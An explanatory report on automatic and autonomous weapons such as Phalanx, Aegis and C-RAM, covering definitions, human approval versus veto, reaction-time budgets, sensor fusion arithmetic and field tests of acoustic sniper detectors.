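# Weapons that sense and respond faster than people: the military advantage and the risks

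## The steps of an automatic engagement and the terms used

In an automatic engagement, a machine carries out every step from detecting an attack to firing a weapon without waiting for a person. For decades, navies have had weapons that can do this. The best known is the Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980 as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. Armies use related machines to shoot down rockets and mortar bombs over their bases, to find snipers from the noise and flash of a shot and, more recently, to fire at small drones.

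Supporters of weapons that react faster than people argue that some attacks arrive before anyone has time to think. Opponents argue that people catch mistakes while they think, and that a mistaken shot between armed states can do far more harm than one missed interception. Part of the disagreement is over words, because people use "autonomous", "automatic" and "in the loop" for very different machines. This section therefore starts by following a single engagement.

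### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a missile is flying low over the sea towards a ship. The ship's radar picks up a faint echo, and a computer has to tell it apart from waves, rain and birds. This step is called detection. A sailor watching a screen or using binoculars could also do it, but more slowly and with lapses in attention. A false alarm is a report of an attack when there was none. Every detector produces some false alarms, because a setting that catches faint signals also picks up more noise.

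Next the machine locates the object. The computer calculates its distance from the delay of the echo, and combines a series of echoes into a track, which it extends to predict where the missile will be a moment later. A person with instruments can do this too, but only for a few objects at a time. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Phalanx has an automatic mode because of this limit, and that an operator normally controls the gun directly but switches it to automatic when more threats are coming than a person can track and engage.

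The next step is classification, in which the computer compares the object's speed, height, heading and any radio signals with stored rules or, in newer systems, with patterns learned from examples. A person would use the same readings, plus things the computer has no record of, such as a remark from a neighbouring ship or a feeling that the answer makes no sense. The typical mistake at this step is misidentification, in which the machine or the crew takes a real object for something else, such as an airliner for a fighter. A more sensitive radar does not by itself prevent this.

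The decision is whether to fire and which target to fire at first. A machine applies conditions that people set beforehand: the object is inbound, fast enough, close enough and not marked as friendly. A person can also consider who might be aboard, what the orders were meant to achieve and what will happen afterwards.

If the answer is yes, motors swing the gun onto the predicted position, whereas a human gunner would first have to find the target in the sights. Engineers use the term slew-to-cue for automatically turning a camera or weapon towards a position reported by a sensor. The computer then times the shot, where a gunner would judge the moment and press the trigger.

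The last step is assessment. The radar checks whether the track has ended, and the gun stops or fires again. A person would look for wreckage and would also want to know whether it came from the intended target. The radar can detect only that the target is gone, so the system would register a destroyed airliner as a success.

Military writers often condense these steps into four: observe, orient, decide and act. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) credits this scheme to the American colonel John Boyd. The longer list is useful because it separates different mistakes. For example, a machine can locate an airliner perfectly and still misidentify it.

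### Latency and sensor fusion

Every step adds latency, the delay between an event and the system's response to it. The time budget is the time an attack leaves for detection, decision and response before it is too late. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar at 6 kilometres, the time budget is 20 seconds. If the crew takes 10 seconds to identify the missile, it will be 3 kilometres closer by the time they finish. Machines have latency too, and faster computers cannot remove all of it, because a heavy gun takes time to turn.

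Sensor fusion means combining readings from several sensors into one estimate of what is there and where it is. For example, a camera may detect the flash of a sniper's shot and a microphone may detect the bang, but sunlight on a windscreen can also cause a flash, and a slammed door can cause a bang. A flash and a bang from the same direction, with the right time between them, are much harder to attribute to anything other than a shot. Combining sensors sometimes adds delay. Sound travels roughly 340 metres per second, so a system that reports a shot only after detecting the bang takes longer to report a distant one.

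The same phrase also covers slower work. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of the software company Palantir that merges data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts for people to query. It is not expected to aim a gun within a second. They argue that a criticism of one military system often does not apply to another, and recommend naming the exact system and what it does.

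### Human approval and human veto

Under human approval, often called having a human "in the loop", the weapon does not fire until a person says yes. Under human veto, called having a human "on the loop", it fires unless a person stops it in time. The difference matters most when the person does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, because the weapon then fires only under veto.

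A single weapon can switch between the two. *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) lists four modes of Aegis, the combat system that the US Navy introduced in the 1980s to defend its ships against missiles and aircraft. In the first, people work with the system to judge when to shoot and at what. In the second, they set the priorities and the computer works out how to meet them. In the third, the operators receive the data but the system runs without them. In the fourth, it does whatever it calculates will best protect the ship. People can override the system in all four modes.

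Singer doubts that we can learn much from the formal arrangement. When the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Aegis was in the first mode and the crew formally authorised the shot. In his reading, they held only a veto in practice, and nobody was willing to use it against the computer. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias. How far it explains that disaster is a question for the accident investigators, but human approval may add very little in general when it is given in two seconds on the basis of a label on a screen.

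A supervisor can veto an engagement only by acting before the weapon fires. If the weapon fires one second after detecting a target and the supervisor needs three seconds to respond, the veto can stop only the next engagement.

### What the American definition covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US policy on these weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." The 2012 version used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

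In the definition, "activated" means that a person turned the weapon on. "Can" refers to what the weapon is able to do, so a gun with an automatic mode plausibly counts even when a sailor is steering it. "Select" excludes what the directive calls semi-autonomous weapons, which may carry out nearly every step of an engagement provided that an operator chose the target. They may acquire, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition in.

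A weapon subject to a human veto still counts as an autonomous weapon system. The directive places it in a subclass, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, in which operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition of an autonomous weapon system does not mention artificial intelligence, learning or speed. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, uses the Phalanx, a design more than forty years old, as his example of an existing autonomous weapon system.

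Many people find it odd to call the Phalanx autonomous. Engineers usually call a device automatic if it follows fixed rules, as a thermostat does, while "autonomous" suggests that it works out its own course in circumstances nobody specified in advance. The Phalanx seems closer to the thermostat. But the distinction blurs as the rules multiply, and there is no agreed place to draw the line. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, observe that the label has been applied to everything from drones to computer viruses, and that it remains unclear in what sense any of these are autonomous. They consider weapons completely beyond human control mostly a conceptual possibility.

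If the Phalanx is classed as an autonomous weapon system, then states have used such weapons for decades, their service record is evidence about the whole class, and a treaty against the class would need an exception for those already in use. If it is classed as automatic, the record is weaker evidence about future weapons. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* reports that no internationally agreed definition existed when the new directive appeared, and that the international debate had made wide use of the 2012 American wording. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still treats the lack of a common meaning as a critical gap. The American text is also due to change, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. The 2023 definition remains a convenient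 reference point, as long as "autonomous" is not taken to imply a mind.

Horowitz would also stop describing human control in terms of loops. He argues that the term implies continuous human supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have, and he would ask instead where human judgement enters. With the Phalanx it enters twice, when a commander authorises its use and when an operator switches it to automatic. That is a fair description, but it also shows a gap, because both judgements concern the general situation rather than the particular object that flies into range ten minutes later.

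### Interception, return fire and attacks the machine begins

Arguments about fast weapons tend to treat speed as one thing. It serves at least three purposes.

Interception means firing at an incoming munition or drone to stop it. C-RAM, a system that protected bases in Iraq and Afghanistan, intercepted rockets and mortar bombs. Singer says it did so without human command. The defender has only the munition's flight time in which to stop it.

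Return fire means firing at the place an attack came from, and so at the people there. It comes too late to stop the first bullet, but fast return fire can prevent a second shot or the shooter's escape, so the deadline depends on what the shooter does next. Singer reported that robot makers had begun to add counter-sniper functions, which track a shooter and mark the spot with a laser. REDOWL is one such robot. One officer told him that there was no technical barrier to replacing the laser with a bullet.

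In the third case, the machine starts the attack instead of responding to incoming fire. Horowitz imagines a commander sending a future combat aircraft into an active war zone with authority to hit enemy bombers. The aircraft launches its missiles once it has identified them. Speed matters here because the commander wants to strike first or fears that the enemy will cut the radio link to a human controller. American doctrine has moved slightly in this direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story of June 2026, quotes revised targeting guidance that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An "action" need not mean firing first, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human always stays in the loop for critical operational decisions.

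It is easy to slide from one of these to the next. The journalist Noah Shachtman remarked to Singer that people feel differently "about the counterpunch than the punch", and he was right. But much of the case for a fast counterpunch comes from interception, which hits an incoming munition, whereas return fire hits a person.

The line between targeting equipment and targeting people is not always clear. The Phalanx can shoot at aircraft, which may have crews. Singer cites a 2006 Pentagon study that suggested letting armed machines destroy hostile weapons while sparing suspected combatants. In his reading, the machines could shoot at tanks and jeeps but not at the people in them, which would be hard in practice because a shell fired at an occupied vehicle can also hit the people inside.

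### What a mistake costs

How sure should a machine be before it fires? A little arithmetic shows why no single answer fits all three uses. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *M* the loss if a real attack goes unanswered, and *W* the loss if the machine fires at something harmless. Holding fire costs *p* × *M* on average, and firing costs (1 − *p*) × *W*. Assuming that the shot works, firing is the cheaper choice when

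*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

These numbers are invented for illustration. Over open sea, a false alarm wastes some ammunition, while a missed missile may sink the ship. If the ship is worth 10,000 times the ammunition, the gun should fire even when the chance that the missile is real is only about one in 10,000. When a weapon returns fire, a wrong shot kills somebody who did nothing. If that life counts equally with the one the shot might save, the weapon should fire only when its target is more likely than not to be the attacker. Many people would demand much more certainty, and the law does not settle such cases by adding up losses. On a tense border, where a wrong shot could start a fight a hundred times worse than the attack it was meant to answer, the required probability rises to 99 per cent.

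So a setting that is sensible for a ship's gun in mid-ocean would be reckless in a turret facing a border post, even if the hardware were identical. The ship's gun can also endanger bystanders, because its rounds may land on people and the object on the radar may be carrying passengers.

The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The goal is for designers to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels", rather than to zero, while the weapon still does its job. The listed causes include software errors, human error, and decoys and spoofing, meaning false signals that an enemy sends on purpose. Because of such deception, *p* in the sum above depends partly on an enemy who may want the machine to fire.

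Strategic writers call the border case inadvertent escalation, which means that a conflict grows because of acts that no leader intended to expand it.

### Four questions for the evidence

The machine's speed compared with a person's is the easiest thing to check, provided that the time is measured from detection to firing. A gun that turns in half a second offers little advantage if the system first takes ten seconds to classify the target.

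It is harder to tell whether speed wins battles. A quick interceptor may save a ship without changing the outcome of the battle, or the other side may adapt by sending more missiles than the gun has rounds for. Tests and service records provide some evidence, but many of the figures come from the weapon's makers or the armed forces that bought it.

Another question is about supervision, and whether a person who can approve or veto an engagement can judge well in the seconds available. Psychologists can count the errors people make with simulated weapons, and accident reports describe what real crews did.

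The remaining question is whether fast weapons make wars start or spread. The evidence is mostly theory and simulation, so claims on either side deserve less confidence.

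## Calculations: how much time an attack leaves, and what combining sensors gains

The time an attack leaves for a response is roughly the distance it still has to cover divided by its speed. The results range from under a second to more than a minute and a half, so only some of these attacks are too fast for a person to respond to.

### From a rifle bullet to an anti-ship missile

At an assumed round average of 600 metres a second, a rifle bullet travels 600 metres in one second. The bang takes almost 1.8 seconds to travel the same distance, so a detector at the target that listens for it can help only after the bullet has arrived.

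A rocket-propelled grenade is slower but is usually fired from closer range. TRADOC's *Soviet RPG-7 Antitank Grenade Launcher* (1976), a US Army training bulletin, gives a launch speed of 117 metres a second. A rocket motor ignites after about 11 metres and accelerates the grenade to up to 294 metres a second. At those speeds, the grenade takes between 0.4 and 0.9 seconds to travel 100 metres. Jungle Snafus' *RPG-7s, LAWs, Molotov Cocktails, and Antitank Hand Grenades*, a weaker source, cites an operator's manual that gives a flight time of 1.3 seconds over 300 metres. If the grenade accelerates steadily from its launch speed to match that figure, it covers the first 100 metres in about 0.6 seconds.

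A mortar bomb climbs steeply before it falls, so it stays in the air longer than the straight-line distance divided by its speed. Ignoring air resistance, its flight time is 2*v* sin *θ* / *g*, where *v* is the launch speed, *θ* the launch angle and *g* the acceleration of gravity. An 81 mm mortar bomb launched at 225 metres a second, a typical speed, and an angle of about 65 degrees takes 41 seconds to reach a target 4 kilometres away, compared with 18 seconds in a straight line at that speed. A bomb launched at the lowest speed that can reach a base 1 kilometre away takes only about 14 seconds.

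Anti-ship missiles often fly a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the earth hides them from the ship's radar. *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (Ousborne, 1993) gives an example in which the radar stands 100 feet above the water and the missile flies at 12 feet. A straight line between them clears the sea out to about 26 kilometres. Radar waves bend slightly around the earth, which extends the distance to about 30 kilometres.

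War on the Rocks' *Red Sky in Morning* reports that the Exocets fired at the American frigate USS *Stark* took almost two minutes to cover 20 nautical miles, a little over 300 metres a second, and that the Russian Kalibr could cover the same distance in 45 seconds. RANE's *The Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile Threat* (2008) gives a similar speed for a missile of the Kalibr family, which covers its last 10 miles in just over 20 seconds. Both sources describe these faster missiles as Mach 3, but Mach 3 near the sea would be about 1,000 metres a second. Their times imply closer to 800, so the table uses that figure.

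The last column uses three invented figures: 10 seconds for a person to approve, 3 seconds to veto, and 5 seconds for the machine's own steps, including the interceptor's flight. An attack must therefore leave at least 15 seconds for approval, or at least 8 for a veto. Experiments on supervisors give better estimates of how long people take.

| Attack | Distance | Speed | Time budget | What a person has time for |
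|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket-propelled grenade | 100 m | 117 rising to 294 m/s (TRADOC) | about 0.6 s | Neither |
| Rifle bullet | 600 m | 600 m/s (assumed average) | 1 s | Neither |
| Supersonic missile, detected late | 10 km | 800 m/s (from War on the Rocks) | 12.5 s | Veto only |
| Mortar bomb, short range | 1 km | 99 m/s at launch (calculated) | 14 s | Veto only |
| Supersonic missile at the radar horizon | 30 km | 800 m/s (from War on the Rocks) | 38 s | Approval |
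| Mortar bomb, longer range | 4 km | 225 m/s at launch | 41 s | Approval |
| Subsonic missile at the radar horizon | 30 km | 300 m/s (from War on the Rocks) | 100 s | Approval |

Armed forces use automatic weapons against these attacks even though three rows leave time for human approval. One reason is that several missiles may arrive together. Ousborne lists coordinated arrival times among the trends in missile design, and four supersonic missiles arriving together leave a crew less than 10 seconds for each. Another reason is that the times are calculated from detection at the horizon, which is the best case. Near a coast, echoes from land and a missile's small radar reflection can make detection much later.

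The last-ditch gun also has only a small part of the available time. If we assume it can reach 1.5 kilometres, a subsonic missile crosses that distance in 5 seconds and a supersonic one in under 2. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, writes for the US Navy that such guns are meant to respond automatically, faster than people can react. That is a sound argument against asking for approval in the last two seconds, but a weaker one against asking earlier, since a crew with a clear track at 20 kilometres could approve firing at that particular object and let the gun choose when to fire.

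People do act within times this short. The U.S. Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* says that rockets and mortars gave soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan "just seconds to take cover". At a base in Iraq, according to DVIDS's *Soldiers Scan Skies for Mortars, Rockets* (2009), an operator tracked incoming rockets within seconds of the first alert and sounded the general alarm. But he was warning people rather than firing, and a mistaken warning does little harm beyond sending people to shelter needlessly. People can also fail when they have longer. The crew of the *Stark* had two minutes and, according to War on the Rocks, failed to respond adequately.

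Defenders can have much more time to return fire than to intercept a shot, even against the same weapon. According to TRADOC, the first grenade fired at an exposed tank from 300 metres has a less than 30 per cent chance of hitting, while a second shot has a better than even chance if the tank is stationary. The tank has 1.3 seconds to stop the first grenade but about 14 to prevent the second, because the attacker must reload and aim again. On the table's assumptions, 14 seconds is nearly enough for approval.

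ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a minimum of five seconds for lethal decisions about people or platforms such as vehicles and ships. It exempts the interception of munitions, including vehicle defences that stop grenades within milliseconds. The effect of the pause depends on the target. A boat approaching at 40 knots covers about 100 metres in five seconds. That is usually acceptable for a destroyer that began tracking the boat a kilometre away.

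### What a slow reaction costs

Even when the defender still has time to respond, a delay means meeting the missile closer to the ship. In an example from Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem*, the defence takes 10 seconds to react, and a missile at Mach 1 travels 3.43 kilometres before the interceptor leaves the launcher.

The interceptor then has to fly out and meet it. Let *R* be the distance at detection, *v* the missile's speed, *t* the reaction time and *u* the interceptor's average speed. If the two fly straight at each other, they meet at a distance from the ship of

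(*R* − *vt*) × *u* / (*u* + *v*).

Suppose the supersonic missile is 30 kilometres away when the defence starts to react, and the interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second. They meet 13 kilometres out if the reaction time is 8 seconds, and about 8 kilometres out if it is 20 seconds. The National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) assumed the 8-second figure for a hypothetical air defence system. Each second of delay brings the meeting point roughly 440 metres closer to the defender.

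Those kilometres matter because they allow another attempt. Suppose that the ship needs 2 seconds after a miss to fire again, and that interception closer than 2 kilometres is useless because the debris would still hit the ship. The faster defence gets three attempts, at about 13, 6 and 3 kilometres, while the slower one gets two. If each attempt succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the outcomes are independent, the missile gets past the faster defence 2.7 per cent of the time and the slower one 9 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative, and assuming independence is optimistic, because whatever made the first interceptor miss, such as jamming or a sharp turn, may well make the next one miss too.

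### Artillery duels, where the budget is minutes

Artillery fights are also races, but they last much longer. When a gun or rocket launcher fires, enemy radar can trace the shot back to its origin, and the crew wants to drive away before the return fire lands. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), an article by an American artillery officer, describes a target 50 kilometres from a rocket launcher. The rocket takes about a minute to reach it. Checking the detection, clearing the airspace, obtaining approval and sending the order take another one to two minutes at best.

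The enemy decides when to leave, and the distance largely fixes the flight time, so software can mainly shorten the middle part. With a 60-second flight, cutting the checks from 90 seconds to 10 would make the reply arrive after 70 seconds instead of 150, but it could not arrive in less than 60. A truck that drives off at 10 metres a second as the rocket takes off is 600 metres away when the rocket lands.

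The Lieber Institute's article identifies validating targets and avoiding conflicts with other airspace users as the main constraints on speed. Without these checks, an outgoing rocket might hit a friendly aircraft. The radar shows where a weapon fired from at one moment, but not what surrounds the weapon or whether it is still there. That missing information also matters for whether an immediate reply is lawful. The ASTARTE program is meant to speed up airspace clearance by tracking who is flying where in real time.

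There is room here for both faster software and human approval. During Army exercises, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven, software that ranks possible targets, matched the efficiency of a team of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war. This is a large saving in staff, but it does not measure how many seconds the software saved in a duel.

### What a second sensor adds

Suppose that a microphone array and a camera each report the direction of a shot, with typical errors of 2 degrees and 0.5 degrees. A plain average would let the worse sensor spoil the better one. The standard method weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, the square of its typical error. The microphones get a weight of 1/2² = 0.25 and the camera 1/0.5² = 4, so the camera supplies 94 per cent of the answer. The typical error of the combined bearing is

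1 / √(0.25 + 4) ≈ 0.49 degrees.

At 600 metres, the combined error is about 5 metres to either side, compared with 5.2 metres for the camera alone and 21 metres for the microphones alone. Adding a poor sensor to a good one improves the bearing very little. Combining two equally good sensors helps more, and a second camera would reduce the error to 0.35 degrees, or 3.7 metres.

Fusion gains more when the sensors measure different things. Radar measures distance well and an infrared camera measures angle well, so together they can locate a missile better than either could alone. Ousborne proposed this pairing for ships, and also proposed using the infrared sensor to tell the radar where to look, which he expected to improve the radar's performance by 8 to 10 decibels, a factor of roughly six to ten. Because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, the radar would detect the same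 object 1.6 to 1.8 times as far away, at least in open air. The late-detected missile in the table would then appear at 16 to 18 kilometres instead of 10, leaving 20 to 22 seconds. On the table's assumptions, this is enough time for approval instead of only a veto. These figures rest on design estimates, not on performance measured on ships.

A second sensor can also remove false alarms. Suppose the microphones and the camera each produce ten an hour, for unrelated reasons, and the system reports a shot only if the two agree within 0.2 seconds. A false flash then matches a false bang if it comes up to 0.2 seconds before or after it, which is a window of 0.4 seconds. Ten false bangs an hour create 4 seconds of such windows, so each false flash has a 4/3,600 chance of falling in one. With ten false flashes an hour, the system would average 10 × 4/3,600, or about 0.011, false alarms an hour.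 That is one every 90 hours, compared with ten an hour from either sensor alone.

The figure of 0.2 seconds applies only if the system has already allowed for the time the sound takes to travel. If the shooter could be anywhere within 600 metres, the bang may arrive up to 1.8 seconds after the flash. With a window that wide, the sensors agree by accident about once every 20 hours. That is still a large improvement, but less than a quarter of the improvement calculated with 0.2 seconds.

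Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more real shots. If each sensor independently detects 90 per cent of them, both detect only 81 per cent. An enemy can lower that share further by suppressing a weapon's heat. Warrior Maven's *Raytheon Engineers Develop New Infrared-Acoustic Sensor to Stop RPGs & ATGMs*, which relays the company's account and gives no performance figures, raises the possibility of such a weapon that only a microphone would pick up. A system that required both signals would miss it.

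### When the sensors are wrong together

Both calculations assumed that the sensors make mistakes independently, but often they do not. A firework, for example, produces a flash and a bang at the same place and time. If fireworks cause just one of each sensor's ten false alarms per hour, the system reports a false shot every hour, about 90 times as often as calculated. Before trusting such a number, one should ask what could set off both sensors at once. Tests on a quiet range may not reveal these shared causes.

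Bearings have the same problem. If both sensors sit on a mast that has twisted by 1 degree, both readings are wrong by 1 degree in the same direction, and no weighting of the readings removes that error. The system still reports a typical error of 0.49 degrees, or 5 metres at 600 metres, but the true figure is about 1.1 degrees, or nearly 12 metres. Understating the error may do more harm than the error itself, because a person told "within 5 metres" has less reason to check the house next door.

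A precise fused track can still be misidentified. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, includes case studies of Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which air defences shot down in 2014.

When threats are rare, a "hostile" label is more likely to be wrong than the accuracy of the equipment suggests. Suppose one aircraft in 1,000 on a route is hostile, and a computer correctly labels 99 per cent of both hostile and harmless aircraft. Among 100,000 aircraft, it correctly labels 99 of the 100 hostile ones but also labels 999 harmless ones as hostile, so a "hostile" label is right only 9 per cent of the time. Another sensor that measures position would locate all 1,098 of these aircraft more precisely but would not change the 9 per cent. Only a different kind of evidence would help, such as a transponder signal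 or a flight plan, and either can be missing or false.

### Waiting for another look

When a sensor reading is ambiguous, taking another usually reduces the error but always takes time. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to handle this trade-off with a method called sequential testing. The tester updates the odds after each observation and stops as soon as they favor one conclusion strongly enough, so the number of observations isn't fixed beforehand.

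In a simple invented example, a sensor looks at a distant object once a second and reads either "missile" or "harmless". Each reading is right 80 per cent of the time, and before the first look both possibilities are equally likely. A "missile" reading multiplies the odds that the object is a missile by 0.8/0.2, or four, and a "harmless" reading divides them by four. The system decides once one kind of reading leads the other by a set number.

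| Required lead | Chance of a wrong decision | Average number of looks | Distance flown meanwhile at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.8 km |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 | 2.4 km |
| 3 | 1.5% | 4.8 | 3.9 km |
| 4 | 0.4% | 6.6 | 5.3 km |
| 5 | 0.1% | 8.3 | 6.7 km |

Beyond the first few steps, each extra step cuts errors to about a quarter and takes a little under two seconds. The added accuracy is worth the delay at 30 kilometres but not at 5. This method needs fewer than five looks on average to get the error rate below 1.5 per cent, whereas a system that always took the same number of looks and followed the majority would need 11. It saves this time on clear cases. Unclear cases take longer than average, so they are the most likely to reach the deadline, and the system must then decide whether to fire based on its weakest evidence.

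How long the system should wait also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. To be 99 per cent sure that an object is a missile, the system needs a lead of four if missiles and harmless objects are equally common, but a lead of nine if only one object in 1,000 is a missile. Against a real missile, reaching a lead of nine takes about 15 seconds on average instead of 7, and the missile flies 12 kilometres in that time. So a setting with an acceptable error rate in battle can produce far too many errors on a quiet patrol, while one that is safe on patrol may be too slow in battle. Ousborne wanted operators to handle such differences through rules set beforehand rather than by reacting to each threat in real time.

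Repeating looks faster helps up to a point. The radar upgrade that Ousborne described points a second beam at a new detection almost immediately. He expected this and better signal processing to cut the time needed to form a track from several seconds to less than one. But if a breaking wave causes a false echo for half a second, a hundred looks in that time are little better than one, because they share a cause, just as the flash and bang of the firework do.

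One can treat human approval as another observation in this scheme, but a slow one. If it takes 10 seconds, a supersonic missile comes 8 kilometres closer in that time, and the sensor could have made ten more observations. The delay can be worthwhile if the person has information that the sensors lack, for example that an airliner is due on that route or that a pilot has just answered the radio.

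## Test results: locating a sniper and pointing a weapon back

Before a weapon can return fire at a sniper, the source of the shot has to be located. Most systems do this with microphones. Armies used sound to locate enemy artillery in the First World War, and in 1995 and 1996 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded prototypes that used it to locate gunfire. According to *DARPA counter-sniper program* (1997), the prototypes used two sounds, the muzzle blast and the bullet's shock wave. Many military detectors still use both sounds.

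### Two sounds from one bullet

The muzzle blast is the bang of hot gas leaving the barrel. It spreads from the gun at the speed of sound, about 343 metres a second in mild weather. A supersonic bullet also makes a sharp crack, because it trails a cone-shaped shock wave, like a speedboat's wake. The bullet travels faster than the sound of the blast, so a person near its path hears the crack first.

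A detector calculates the direction of a sound from differences in when it reaches each microphone. If two microphones are half a metre apart, a sound from straight ahead reaches both at once, and a sound from directly to one side reaches the far one about 1.5 milliseconds late. Half that delay means the source is 30 degrees off centre. Two microphones are not enough to tell front from back, so real arrays have more. Boomerang, a detector that the US Army bought for its vehicles in Iraq, has seven on a mast. The detector also has to correct the direction of the crack, which reaches the microphones from a point along the bullet's path and would lead a soldier to look there instead of towards the gun.

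The distance to the shooter comes from the gap between the two sounds. Liang, Aronson and Hauptmann (2019), in *Technical Report of the Video Event Reconstruction and Analysis (VERA) System*, use this gap to locate gunmen from bystanders' videos. In the simplest case, the bullet passes right beside the microphones. If *R* is the distance, *c* the speed of sound and *v* the bullet's average speed, the gap is *R*/*c* − *R*/*v*, and so

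*R* = gap / (1/*c* − 1/*v*).

A bullet fired from 600 metres away at an average speed of 700 metres a second passes close by after 0.86 seconds, and the muzzle blast arrives after 1.75 seconds. The formula converts the 0.89-second gap back into 600 metres. The table repeats the calculation for shorter distances, keeping the same average speed for simplicity.

| Distance | Bullet and crack arrive | Blast arrives | Gap | Alert, if processing takes 1 s |
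|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.14 s | 0.29 s | 0.15 s | 1.3 s |
| 300 m | 0.43 s | 0.87 s | 0.45 s | 1.9 s |
| 600 m | 0.86 s | 1.75 s | 0.89 s | 2.7 s |

RTX's product sheet, *Boomerang Gunshot Detection*, advertises the shooter's position "in less than one second". For a distant shot, that second can only start when the sound of the shot arrives. At 600 metres, the alert may come 2.7 seconds after the sniper pulled the trigger and almost two seconds after the bullet went past. Boomerang was originally required to locate the shooter within a second of the shot, but only at ranges of 50 to 150 metres, where the sound takes at most 0.44 seconds to arrive.

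The formula also needs the bullet's speed, which the system has to assume. If it assumes 700 metres a second and the bullet actually averages 600, it will place a shooter 600 metres away at about 504 metres. Liang and colleagues warn that a bullet can lose half its speed over 700 metres in some conditions. They advise users to enter a wide range of speeds, which makes the answer more reliable but less precise.

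One test of the method used three videos of the 2017 shooting at a Las Vegas concert. From a single gunshot, the possible areas overlapped at the north wing of the Mandalay Bay Hotel, where the gunman had been. This shows that the physics works even with phone recordings. But people marked the two sounds by hand and already knew where the gunman had been, so the test is little evidence of how often an automatic system would be right.

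### Quiet guns, slow bullets and echoes

A subsonic bullet makes no shock wave, so a single small array cannot use the gap between shock wave and muzzle blast to find the distance. It can still get a direction from the blast. A suppressor muffles the blast but not the crack of a supersonic bullet, so the system may detect that a bullet went past without being able to locate the gun. Boomerang's developer does not claim that it detects shots from suppressed weapons. A suppressed gun firing subsonic bullets makes very little sound for microphones to pick up.

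An infrared camera can fill some of these gaps, because burning propellant also makes a flash that is brightest in the infrared. Light covers 600 metres in two millionths of a second, so a camera is the only one of these sensors that can report the shot before the bullet lands. In the example above, it could give up to 0.86 seconds of warning, minus processing time. However, it needs a clear view of the muzzle, and a single camera gives the shooter's direction but not the distance.

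Together, the two kinds of sensor can measure the distance to a sniper without an estimate of the bullet's speed. The flash marks the moment of firing, so the distance is the delay before the bang multiplied by the speed of sound. With a delay of 1.75 seconds and a speed of sound of 343 metres a second, the sniper is about 600 metres away.

Echoes are harder to deal with. *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021) compares a recording from Kruger National Park in South Africa, where the blast is a simple pulse, with one from an American city, where it is a long smear. In a built-up area, sound from one shot can keep arriving by indirect routes for several seconds. Calhoun and his colleagues work for ShotSpotter, which sells gunshot location to police forces. To deal with echoes, the company spreads many sensors across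 a neighbourhood. Each sensor receives a different pattern of echoes, so only the most direct sounds fit together into one consistent location. A vehicle with a single mast cannot make this check.

### The detectors on trial

An early field test involved REDOWL, the counter-sniper payload for the PackBot robot. SpaceWar's *Advanced Sniper Detection System For iRobot PackBot Unveiled* (2005), the developers' own announcement, reports that testers fired more than 150 rounds from 9 mm pistols, M-16s and AK-47s at a rifle and trapshooting range, all from over 100 metres. REDOWL located the source 94 per cent of the time, failing on about nine shots in 150.

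That is a good result for a prototype, but it is hard to interpret. The announcement does not specify how close an estimate had to be for a shot to count as located, and it gives no false-alarm rate. A shooting range is also usually open ground, without the echoes and slamming doors of a street. Even on the same range, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89 to 97 per cent, because the test included only 150 shots.

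The announcement's claim that REDOWL located mortars on the first shot is another reason for caution. Three days later, Lipchitz (2005), in *BU technology is the brain behind new military robot prototype*, reported that the developers were still adding mortar fire and rocket-propelled grenades to the sounds REDOWL could recognise. Lipchitz also describes the hardware, a book-sized box with cameras, a thermal imager and lasers, and an acoustic sensor based on work on human hearing and cochlear implants.

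Boomerang has seen far more service, with more than 12,000 systems in the field, according to RTX. The company claims a detection rate above 95 per cent and no false alerts from noises other than bullets. BBN, the developer, separately reports less than one false detection per thousand hours at vehicle speeds below 80 km/h. RTX's product sheet does not describe the tests behind its figures, so we can't tell how many shots the tests used or whether any were fired in a town.

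The low false-alarm rate has a plausible explanation. An instructor quoted in *Shooter-detection 'Boomerangs' helping in Iraq* (Soza, 2009) said the system responds only to supersonic rounds, so a firework cannot set it off. Detecting a signal that fireworks do not make solves the shared-cause problem from the previous section. But the instructor worked for a contractor, as did the installer who told Soza that soldiers could trust the system. The article is better evidence of how soldiers used Boomerang. The $15,000 device gave an audible and visual warning with the shooter's direction and distance, and the soldiers then fired back themselves.

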